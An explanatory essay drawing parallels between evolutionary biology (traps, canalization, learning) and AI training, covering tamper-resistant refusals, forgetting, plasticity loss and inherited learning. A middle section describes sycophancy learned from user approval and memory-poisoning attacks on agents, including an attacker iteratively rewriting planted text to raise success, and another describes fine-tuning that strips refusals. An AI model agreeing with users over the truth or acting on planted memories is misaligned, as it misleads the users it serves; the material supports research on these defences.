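*Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* notes that people can confuse canalization, which is insensitivity to disturbance, with plasticity, which is a response to it. The two are opposites only within a single trait, because plasticity in one trait can keep another stable. A person's body temperature stays stable because sweating and shivering change with conditions. The learning beetle gets similar nutrition every summer because it changes its diet, whereas the willow-lover always eats the same diet and its nutrition varies greatly. A flat reaction norm can therefore mean either that nothing in the organism responds to conditions or that several responses cancel out the effect of those conditions.

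Flexible processes can also make evolution easier. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) gives the example of limbs in four-legged animals and their relatives. Early in development a limb contains only the precursors of bone and inner skin, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. A mutation that changes the skeleton therefore doesn't need matching mutations in all the other tissues.

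Prepared learning, as in the flies that learned more easily about odors than colors, makes an animal flexible in some respects and resistant in others. *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias* (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2020) describes young laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys but did not learn to fear flowers or a toy rabbit in the same way. However, an earlier study had taught rhesus monkeys to fear kitchen utensils, so the bias makes some lessons harder but not impossible.

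### Can an AI model's refusals resist retraining?

Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. If they release the weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and may remove the refusals, on purpose or by accident. A developer might therefore want a model that learns new tasks easily but whose refusals and values are hard to change.

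In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) compare machine learning with twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which paid little attention to how organisms develop. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, they explain why development matters for later changes. Different sets of genes regulate different parts of an animal, so evolution can alter one part without disturbing the rest. Training a neural network on a new task changes the whole network, and nothing preserves the old behavior. Erden and Faltings discuss the loss of knowledge (catastrophic forgetting), but the same reasoning suggests that a model could also lose its refusals.

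Researchers who try to protect refusals mostly treat this as a security problem. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated an attacker's retraining during the model's own training and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The model resisted retraining much better than models with earlier protections, but it lost some general knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this method and another, and found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat the protection (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

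O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats from the data before training began. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. This protection against weight updates did not extend to in-context learning, since the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context.

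Hidden variation helps explain the difference between these methods. Refusal training often leaves the underlying ability in place, so later training can expose it, much as heat exposed the flies' genetic differences. Filtering the training data leaves much less to expose. The flies differed from one another, and Waddington had to breed them for many generations to bring the relevant genes together, whereas every copy of an AI model contains the same hidden ability, so an attacker needs to expose it in only one.

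The disturbances also differ, because Siegal and Bergman measured robustness by averaging over random mutations, while an attacker can keep changing a model's weights until something works. A model that withstands most changes to its weights may still fail against one that an attacker finds.

Ji, Wang and colleagues found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that further training tends to return a model to how it behaved before safety training, which they compare to a spring returning to its original length. The effect was stronger in the larger models they tested.

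Making refusals resistant to change could also make the developer's own mistakes harder to fix. If a model refuses harmless medical questions, for example, the developer would have to overcome the same protection to correct this.

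## When plastic responses follow misleading cues

Plastic traits are more vulnerable to bad influences than traits that resist change, because they keep following a cue after it has stopped being useful. The cue-following beetle eats birch after a wet spring, a rule that works as long as only rain makes the ground wet. Suppose a farmer starts watering the beetles' valley every spring. The beetle now eats birch every summer, including the summers when birch is toxic.

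In an evolutionary trap, a once-reliable cue now leads an organism to a harmful choice. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) warned in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall too low before it adapts. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) give two criteria for showing that a trap exists, drawn partly from *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013). The animals must prefer the bad option, or at least fail to avoid it, and those that choose it must survive or reproduce less well than the others.

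Animals in a severe trap prefer the bad option, while those in an equal-preference trap treat the bad and good options alike. This difference can decide whether a population survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beetle averages 2 offspring on a clean willow and 0.5 on a sprayed one, and that 20% of willows are sprayed. If beetles don't distinguish between the trees, they average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 offspring, and the population grows. If spraying makes the leaves so attractive that 80% of beetles end up on sprayed trees, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the population shrinks. The harm from an equal-preference trap is proportional to how common the bad option is, but animals in a severe trap seek out the bad option even where it is rare.

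### Documented traps and their losses

The mayfly *Ephoron virgo* lives in the riverbed as a larva and survives only a few hours as an adult. Females fly upstream before laying their eggs on the water, which makes up for the drift of eggs and larvae downstream. They recognize water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Asphalt under a street lamp also reflects horizontally polarized light.

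Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied swarming mayflies at a bridge over the Danube in Hungary. The bridge's lamps drew females up from the river. Many then laid their eggs on the road and died, and on some nights dead mayflies and eggs covered parts of it several centimeters deep. About 99% of the bodies were female. To test the effect of polarization, the team placed polarized and unpolarized lights of equal intensity above the river on four evenings, and the polarized light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that eggs laid on such surfaces generally fail to hatch. The counts show heavy losses at the bridge, but not what share of the river's mayflies died there.

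Robertson and Blumstein list cases in which researchers measured a trap's effect on a whole population or on reproduction. People planted trees in the preferred habitat of the endangered Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard. The trees gave its predators perches, and the trap wiped out one of the lizard's two remaining populations. Some endangered bark beetles lay their eggs in timber stored at logging sites, and their offspring die in the sawmill. Moving the timber to central depots, away from the beetles, would raise their reproductive success by an estimated 5% to 23%.

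About half of the species with a well-documented evolutionary trap are endangered, a higher share than among birds, mammals or amphibians generally. Robertson and Blumstein concede that this may only reflect biologists' interest in rare species.

### Cues that another species manipulates

A misleading cue can become more convincing over time if another species produces it, whereas asphalt doesn't become more like water. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, and the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or chicks out. The host feeds the chick that destroyed its brood because an egg in the nest used to be a reliable sign of its own offspring. Hosts reject eggs that look different from their own, so cuckoos whose eggs resemble the host's leave more descendants.

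A host that rejects eggs too readily will throw out some of its own. Suppose a host with four eggs notices that one looks odd, and that a cuckoo may have replaced it, with probability P. If the host removes the odd egg, three of its own remain in either case. If the host keeps it, it raises four chicks with probability 1 − P and none otherwise, an average of 4(1 − P). Removing the egg is better only if 3 > 4(1 − P), or P > ¼. The more closely cuckoo eggs resemble the host's, the more likely it is that a slightly odd egg is the host's own, and when P is below ¼ the host does better to keep it.

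Learning doesn't reliably solve this problem. A host could learn from its first brood what its chicks look like and reject any that look different. But if the first chick it raised was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks from then on.

### When learning helps and when it makes a trap worse

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) argues that learning often can't free animals from traps, because an animal has to notice the cue, respond, experience the outcome, and connect that outcome to the cue. The mayfly makes its choice once and then dies. A frog that lays eggs in a pond usually leaves before the pond dries out, so it never finds out that its tadpoles died. An animal whose food has always varied in quality may treat a run of bad meals as normal variation.

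Learning works when the outcome is quick, clear and survivable. In Mery and Kawecki's 2002 experiment, quinine turned a fruit that is normally a good place to lay eggs into something like a trap. Quinine tastes bad immediately, and even ordinary flies learned to avoid the fruit within four hours. Northern quolls, small Australian predators, can die from eating a large cane toad, a poisonous introduced species. But a quoll that survives eating a small, unpleasant toad learns to avoid large ones too.

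Animals can learn harmful habits when the reward is immediate and the harm comes later. Cape gannets, which are seabirds, learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish are easy to catch. These fish are poor food for their chicks, but the habit persists because each trip rewards the parent.

In *Foraging bumblebees acquire a preference for neonicotinoid-treated food with prolonged exposure* (Arce, Ramos Rodrigues and colleagues, 2018), ten laboratory bumblebee colonies could choose for ten days between plain sugar water and sugar water with a low or a higher dose of thiamethoxam, a common pesticide. At first the regular foragers made 42% of their visits to the plain feeders, where chance would give 33%, so they seemed to avoid the pesticide. By the last day they made only 28% of their visits there, and the colonies were drinking 26% to 28% more of each pesticide solution than of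 the plain one. When the experimenters rearranged the feeders halfway through, the bees sought out the pesticide in its new places.

Bumblebees are generally capable learners and quickly overcome an inborn preference for blue when flowers of another color offer a reward. Thiamethoxam, a neonicotinoid, acts on nerve receptors involved in learning and memory, so the pesticide may itself produce a false reward. The experiment did not identify the mechanism or measure harm to the colonies, which other experiments have linked to realistic doses. *No evidence for neonicotinoid preferences in the bumblebee Bombus impatiens* (Muth, Gaxiola and Leonard, 2020) found no preference for neonicotinoids in another species. Its tests ran for at most 24 hours, too short to rule out a preference that takes days to form, but the effect may not extend to all bumblebees.

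The break-even calculation for learners assumed that experience leads to the right choice. With false feedback, a learner's final accuracy *q* can fall below the fixed strategy's accuracy *p*, and a better learner picks up the harmful habit sooner. The learner then falls further behind with each choice, so it can't outperform the fixed strategy however long it lives.

### Planted text in an agent's memory

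An AI agent with persistent memory can be misled in a similar way by what it reads. Text that looks like a user's preference or an established procedure is normally worth storing and acting on later. But agents also read emails, web pages and documents by strangers, some of whom write text so that agents will store it.

Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct attempts, by 31 companies, to make assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and they typically hid the request behind a button that offered to summarize a web page. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

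*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how a planted text affects an agent's later behavior. The agent worked through series of 3 to 35 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task was a new session, and only the memory system carried information between sessions. The planted text was in one result that the agent received in the first session. It affected at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used.

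Four of the five systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved it, from 33% to 90% of later sessions. When a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time. After the agent had acted on it, the memory system sometimes recorded what happened as a new note. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make an instruction look like an established practice, in which case the agent's own behavior becomes evidence for the false cue.

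A longer history weakened the effect. When the agent already had about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the planted text affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with one memory system. With another system, it still affected at least one later session in 45% of runs.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates than Yang and colleagues found. Across ten models without defenses, planted memories changed the answer in 55% to 67% of 1,227 test cases, although the same models were 91% to 97% accurate when their memory was intact. One reason for the difference is that each case ends with a question designed to call up the planted memory, whereas Yang and colleagues gave their agents ordinary tasks.

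Gao and colleagues also tested filters that check each record before storing it. These worked fairly well against a single, openly harmful record. They often failed when several plausible records were harmful only in combination, or when a record stayed harmless until a particular situation came up. The problem is similar to the cuckoo host's, because stricter checks also discard useful memories, and a record can look right the one time the filter checks it.

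### Approval as a poor sign of good work

Users can mislead an agent without meaning to. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model that adapts to their approval may learn to agree with them instead of correcting them, which researchers call sycophancy. As with the gannets, the reward is immediate, while the harm from bad advice comes later, often with no feedback to the agent.

Most tests so far concern what an agent remembers about a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement, although context about the user did not increase agreement in OpenAI's GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that they were more sycophantic with these systems than when they read the earlier conversations. Extracting memories accounted for much of the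 increase. One possible explanation is that a summary such as "the user believes X" keeps the belief but loses the doubts around it.

These tests don't establish that models become more sycophantic by learning from approval, because a model might agree more with any described person, whether or not the description fits the actual user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets up a comparison that can separate these cases by asking the same question with no description, with the right person's description, and with a very different person's description.

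Approval affects weights more directly when a developer trains on it, as Cursor does with Composer. Cursor's published comparison relies on users' reactions too, so it can't detect a fault that users find only weeks later. An automated search that keeps whatever scores best has the same weakness if the score is a poor measure, and its mistakes pass to later versions. An agent's behavior can also drift through ordinary use, without any misleading cue.

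### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is how fast the cue can change. A cuckoo lineage improves its eggs over many generations, while its hosts evolve too. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text, test each version in simulated tasks, and use the results to write the next one. This raised the share of affected runs from 15–46% to 30–71%. The revised texts also worked on three models they had not been written for. An attacker could plausibly run this search in hours, between two updates of the targeted agent.

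Planted text can also cause a wider range of behavior in a language model than asphalt can in a mayfly. Asphalt can only trigger egg-laying, a response mayflies already have. A language model takes both facts and instructions from text, so an attacker can plant instructions for actions unrelated to the agent's task.

Animals that follow misleading cues leave fewer offspring, so natural selection works against this behavior. When a planted memory leads an AI agent to recommend the wrong supplier, the user bears the loss, and the model is selected against only if the user notices and switches to another. Microsoft warns that users may not notice the manipulation.

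AI systems are easier to correct than animals. Users can delete a planted memory after finding it, and a developer can change every copy of an assistant at once. Microsoft reports that several manipulations it had learned of no longer work on its assistant, Copilot.

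## Forgetting and loss of plasticity in neural networks

A developer can correct every copy of a model at once by updating its weights, but the same update can remove existing abilities. Large language models are neural networks, made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Different tasks rely on many of the same weights, so training on one task also changes how the network performs others.

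A network whose weights change easily loses old abilities, while one with protected weights learns little. Stephen Grossberg described this problem in the 1980s as the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning as improving with experience while preserving useful earlier abilities, which requires both stability and plasticity.

Neural networks can fail at continued learning in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new material overwrites earlier abilities. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new material, whether or not it remembers the old.

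### Forgetting on two tasks

McCloskey and Cohen identified and named catastrophic forgetting in 1989, according to Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. An invented network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how it happens. Training on a task adjusts the weights to reduce the task's error:

- error on task A = 10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²
- error on task B = (w₁ + w₂ − 4)²

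Training on A sets both weights to 1, which leaves no error on A and an error of 4 on B. Training on B alone then raises both weights equally until each is 2. This brings the error on B to zero but raises the error on A to 10.1, because A depends heavily on w₁ and training on B does not hold w₁ at 1. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 3 would also have brought the error on B to zero, with an error of only 0.4 on A.

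Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, using the same shuffle for every image. Each new shuffle made a new task of equal difficulty. When they then trained the network on a second shuffle, its accuracy on the first fell steeply, and it kept falling with more training and more tasks.

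### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. In the example, training on both errors together settles at w₁ = 1.02 and w₂ = 2.80, with an error of 0.33 on A and 0.03 on B. A deliberately simple version of replay, which only stores examples and trains on them, outperformed many sophisticated methods on standard tests. But replay requires storing the old data, which may be private, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store has to grow with the number of tasks.

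Their own remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. They took the idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months while it learns other things, and erasing those connections erases the skill. When the network learns task B after task A, EWC minimizes

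L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on B, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on A. Fᵢ measures how sharply the network's performance on A worsens when that weight changes, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after training on A, and it pulls hardest on the weights that matter most for A.

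The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The most probable weights given both tasks best combine a good fit to B's data with a high probability given A's data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate that probability with a bell curve centered on the old weights, and Fᵢ determines how narrow the curve is for each weight.

In the example, F is 20 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂. The table compares EWC (λ = 1) with a penalty that protects both weights equally.

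| Training on B | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| No penalty | 2 | 2 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 2.05 |
| EWC | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

EWC does exactly as well as replay here, without keeping any of A's data, because its penalty happens to equal A's error. In a real network the penalty only approximates that error, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their old values.

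The digit experiment showed the same pattern. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network remembered the first task better but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring it up to one point per game, with one point for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total never rose above 1, while the network with EWC learned to play several games. That network also had a few weights reserved for each game and a store of recent play to learn from, so it combined all three kinds of remedy.

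A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which shares the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but found that the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. Penalties like EWC's also tend to fail when new categories arrive one after another and the network has to tell them all apart without knowing which task an input belongs to.

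A third remedy gives each task its own weights. Progressive networks, for example, add a new column of units for each task and leave the old columns unchanged. This prevents forgetting, but the network keeps growing. Adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, use less memory. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Adapters work for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

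### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether standard networks can keep learning indefinitely. Psychologists had noticed around 2000 that networks can lose the ability to learn, but few researchers had trained modern networks long enough to see how serious the problem was.

Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder, and the network was tested only on the current pair, so forgetting could not lower its score. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

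In the second test, a network learned to sort pictures into five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its earlier learning helped at first, and it beat networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind them, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting again could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old categories.

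In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. The standard method did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. When Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant, the robot improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The failure therefore doesn't require a changing environment, because the experience a robot learns from changes as its behavior does. They note that most experiments of this kind stop at about three million steps, just before the collapse. Forgetting and loss of plasticity acted together in this test, since the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn it.

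### Why plasticity declines

Only the weights of such a network change over time. They begin as small random numbers, and Dohare and colleagues found that three useful properties of this starting state disappear as the network loses plasticity.

**Inactive units.** A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes that sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Training adjusts a unit's weights according to how its output affects the error, so the weights of such a "dead" unit no longer change. In one series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of units died, and the share rose to about 60% with Adam, a widely used training method.

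The average size of the weights increased steadily. Large weights often slow learning because they can make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and barely sensitive to others.

**Falling rank.** The effective rank of a layer is roughly the number of units needed to reproduce its output. Dohare and colleagues calculate it as exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the layer's output that lies along its *k*th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, and the layer's many units have little variety in their outputs for new learning to build on.

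These causes do not fully explain the problem. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left all three measures about the same.

### Resetting little-used units

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which restores some of the random starting state during training. It adds four steps to ordinary training.

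1. Each unit has a usefulness score *u*, which every update changes to 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here *h* is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At a very low rate, the method picks the unit with the lowest score. In a layer of 512 units, this was about one unit every 200 updates.
3. The chosen unit gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights become zero, so the reset does not disturb what the rest of the network does.
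4. The method then leaves the unit alone for a period, such as 1,000 updates. Otherwise its score of zero would make it the next one to go.

Dohare and colleagues compare this to variation and selection among units. Networks trained this way kept learning in all three tests and had almost no dead units. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, such a network needed about 10 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 125 for a network trained from scratch. Two older methods also helped, but only within a narrow range of settings. Both shrink all the weights toward zero, and one also adds random noise.

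The remedy does not prevent forgetting. The score measures only how useful a unit is for current data, so a unit that mattered for the first task but is idle during the hundredth may be reset. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score that also counts past usefulness, but they did not test one.

They also did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. They expect plasticity loss to matter little when a developer trains a model once and then fine-tunes it on a few tasks. It could matter more for a model like Cursor's Composer, which would go through about 1,750 updates a year at one update every five hours. However, these updates all concern programming, while the ImageNet tasks had little in common.

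### What happens in large language models

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger models forget more during repeated fine-tuning. Inductive Bias summarizes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training it to imitate given answers. How much a model forgets depends on how far the training shifts its answers on the new task.

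Replay, which mixes older text into the new training data, is the best-tested way to keep a language model's general knowledge current. Ibrahim and colleagues used a small fraction of older text, and they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) at the start of the new training, then lowered it again. In tests on models of up to 10 billion weights, the updated models matched ones retrained on all the old and new text together. In Apple's TiC-LM project, which used web text collected over several years, a good schedule also reduced computation to between a third and a half of what retraining requires.

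This approach updates a model in large batches. Fallah and colleagues instead tried to have the model learn from each interaction as it happened. Their system, CLaaS (continual learning as a service), stores an agent's recent attempts and their scores, trains an adapter on them in the background, and loads the updated adapter into the running model. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, which had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved.

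The test had 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, Fallah and colleagues measured the model's success on all five groups. They defined forgetting as the average drop from a group's best result to its final one.

| Method | Success at the end | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in the context | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
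| Weight updates, PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from a numerical score, while self-distillation also learns from feedback in words. All three beat learning in context, which did slightly worse than no adaptation. By contrast, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that replaying earlier attempts in the context produced most of the gain in their test. One likely reason is that their agents met similar problems in an unchanging setting, where old attempts remained useful, while this attacker kept changing.

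In CLaaS, replaying each stored attempt for up to 25 updates improved results with REINFORCE++, but replaying it for up to 50 made training unstable, because by then the attempts came from a version of the model that differed too much from the current one.

All five groups contain the same kind of task, so the forgetting scores don't measure whether an update damages unrelated abilities, such as writing code or translating. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype.

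Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, change the structure of the model itself. They see a standard language model as having memory at two extreme speeds, with a context that changes with every word and weights that never change after release. Their design replaces some of the weights with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If a fast block loses something while learning, a slower one may still hold it and can help restore it.

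The researchers converted Llama 3 models of up to eight billion weights to this design and tested them on sorting text into categories introduced in sequence, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The converted models did better than EWC and in-context learning. In another test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. A standard model lost most of the benefit when it learned the languages one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the standard model did when it learned each language separately.

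Behrouz told an interviewer that he doubted the method was enough to achieve continual learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough because it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model to update.

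### How large were the systems?

Most of this evidence comes from systems far smaller than the leading commercial models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders estimate has about a trillion weights.

| Method | Largest test described here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Small networks for digits and Atari games | Large models and categories that arrive in sequence |
| Continual backpropagation | Small networks for pictures and simulated robots | Forgetting, and language models |
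| Replay of older text | Language models with 10 billion weights | Models a hundred times larger |
| Nested Learning | Converted models of 8 billion weights, and new ones of 1.3 billion | Learning skills in real use |
| CLaaS | One model of about 8 billion weights, on one task | Effects on unrelated abilities |
| Cursor's frequent retraining | A commercial programming model | Abilities that users rarely need |

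According to Inductive Bias, nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale, and what companies call continual learning is mostly frequent releases, adapters and memory outside the model. Cursor's Composer comes closest to online updates, and the tests Cursor runs before each release should catch some forgetting.

### Comparison with the biological costs and limits

Catastrophic forgetting resembles a trade-off between environments, because weights that suit task B may be wrong for task A, much as a water flea's long spine is a disadvantage without predators. But the flea's trade-off comes from the energy that a spine requires, while the two-weight network could have solved both tasks almost perfectly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks usually have many solutions that work for both tasks. Forgetting happens because nothing in ordinary training steers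 the weights toward them.

The closer biological parallel is relaxed selection. When a beetle lineage eats only willow for many generations, the enzymes it needs to eat birch can deteriorate because selection no longer maintains them. Similarly, training on B does nothing to maintain an ability that only A requires. Replaying examples from A helps maintain it, as an occasional year on birch would help maintain the enzymes. Training can overwrite an ability within hours, while random mutations damage unused genes over thousands of generations.

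Loss of plasticity has no exact match in the classic list of the costs and limits of plasticity, which treats the capacity to change as constant. In a neural network, that capacity declines with training. Some animals also learn less readily as they age. A gosling, for example, can imprint only during its first days. Selection may have favored that limit, because a gosling usually needs to identify its mother only once. The decline in networks is a side effect of the training method, and Dohare and colleagues showed that a different method can prevent it.

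Forgetting and loss of plasticity both make learning less worthwhile in the break-even calculation. A learner that forgets has to sample again each time old conditions return. Loss of plasticity lowers the accuracy *q* that the learner reaches after sampling, so it takes longer to overtake the fixed strategy, or never does.

An animal's offspring do not inherit its loss of plasticity, because each grows a new nervous system, but copies of an updated network start with the same dead units and overgrown weights as the original.

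## What changes when learned improvements are passed on

Copies of an updated network inherit its improvements and its damage, while a beetle's offspring have to sample the trees for themselves. In the break-even calculation, the learner's early mistakes therefore count once per generation for beetles, but only once in total for a lineage that inherits what was learned.

Passing on learned improvements is Lamarckian inheritance. It goes further than the Baldwin effect, in which learning only influences which genes spread. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) measures how much Lamarckian inheritance could speed up adaptation. The paper traces the idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who predicted that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones, partly because they could pass on acquired traits directly.

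### How an AI lineage inherits what it learned

The simplest way to pass on learned improvements is to train the next version of a model on data from the use of the current one, as Cursor does.

Developers also use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can inherit traits that the developers never meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues first showed this and call it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves owls, then have it produce number sequences. They remove any answer that refers to owls, then use the rest to train a student that started as the same model. The student sometimes takes on the teacher's preference.

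*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although broader questions can carry a trait between different models. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a common technique for training adapters.

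Stored skills and memories are easier to pass on, because they are text or code that a developer can copy into another agent without changing any weights. A skill that one agent rewrote after a failure can help a new agent on its first task. Copying would also pass on any planted memories.

Some agents also edit their own code. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help, but nobody found a practical way to build one. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It keeps an archive of coding agents and picks some as parents, and each parent produces a new agent by adding a feature to its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites later systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task,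 according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao compare how quickly different kinds of lineage recover after conditions change. Their model is abstract, but an invented example can illustrate it. Each day, every copy of a purchasing agent orders a part from supplier A or supplier B. Only one supplier delivers that day, and it is the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose that supplier leaves *m* copies for the next day, and the others leave none. Supplier A delivers with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the copies orders from A.

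The lineage multiplies by *mf* on days when A delivers and by *m*(1 − *f*) on the other days. Its expected logarithmic growth per day is therefore

I_p(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If A delivers on 80% of days, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies order from A. A single copy would do better by always choosing A, since it would be right 80% of the time instead of 68%. But if every copy did that, the lineage would end on the first day that B delivered. The mix is a form of diversifying bet-hedging, as in the beetle whose eggs hatch into some offspring that prefer willow and others that prefer birch.

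Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by having a different mix, I_p(p) − I_p(f). The ln *m* terms cancel, which leaves

R_p(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the environment's probabilities (p, 1 − p) and the lineage's (f, 1 − f). Information theorists use it to measure how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

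Suppose the suppliers used to be equally reliable, so the lineage inherited f = 0.5, and then A's reliability rose to 0.8. The regret is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.193. After ten days, the lineage would typically be about 15% as large as a perfectly adapted one that started at the same size. If it closes half the gap to the best mix by moving to f = 0.65, the regret falls to about 0.054, and after ten days the lineage would typically be about 58% as large. Halving the gap removes almost three quarters of the regret because regret grows with the square of the gap near the best mix.

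### Selection, inherited learning and search

In Lo and Zhao's comparison, the best mix changes once and then stays the same. A small share of the population, the adapted lineage, happens to have the new best mix already, while everyone else has the old one.

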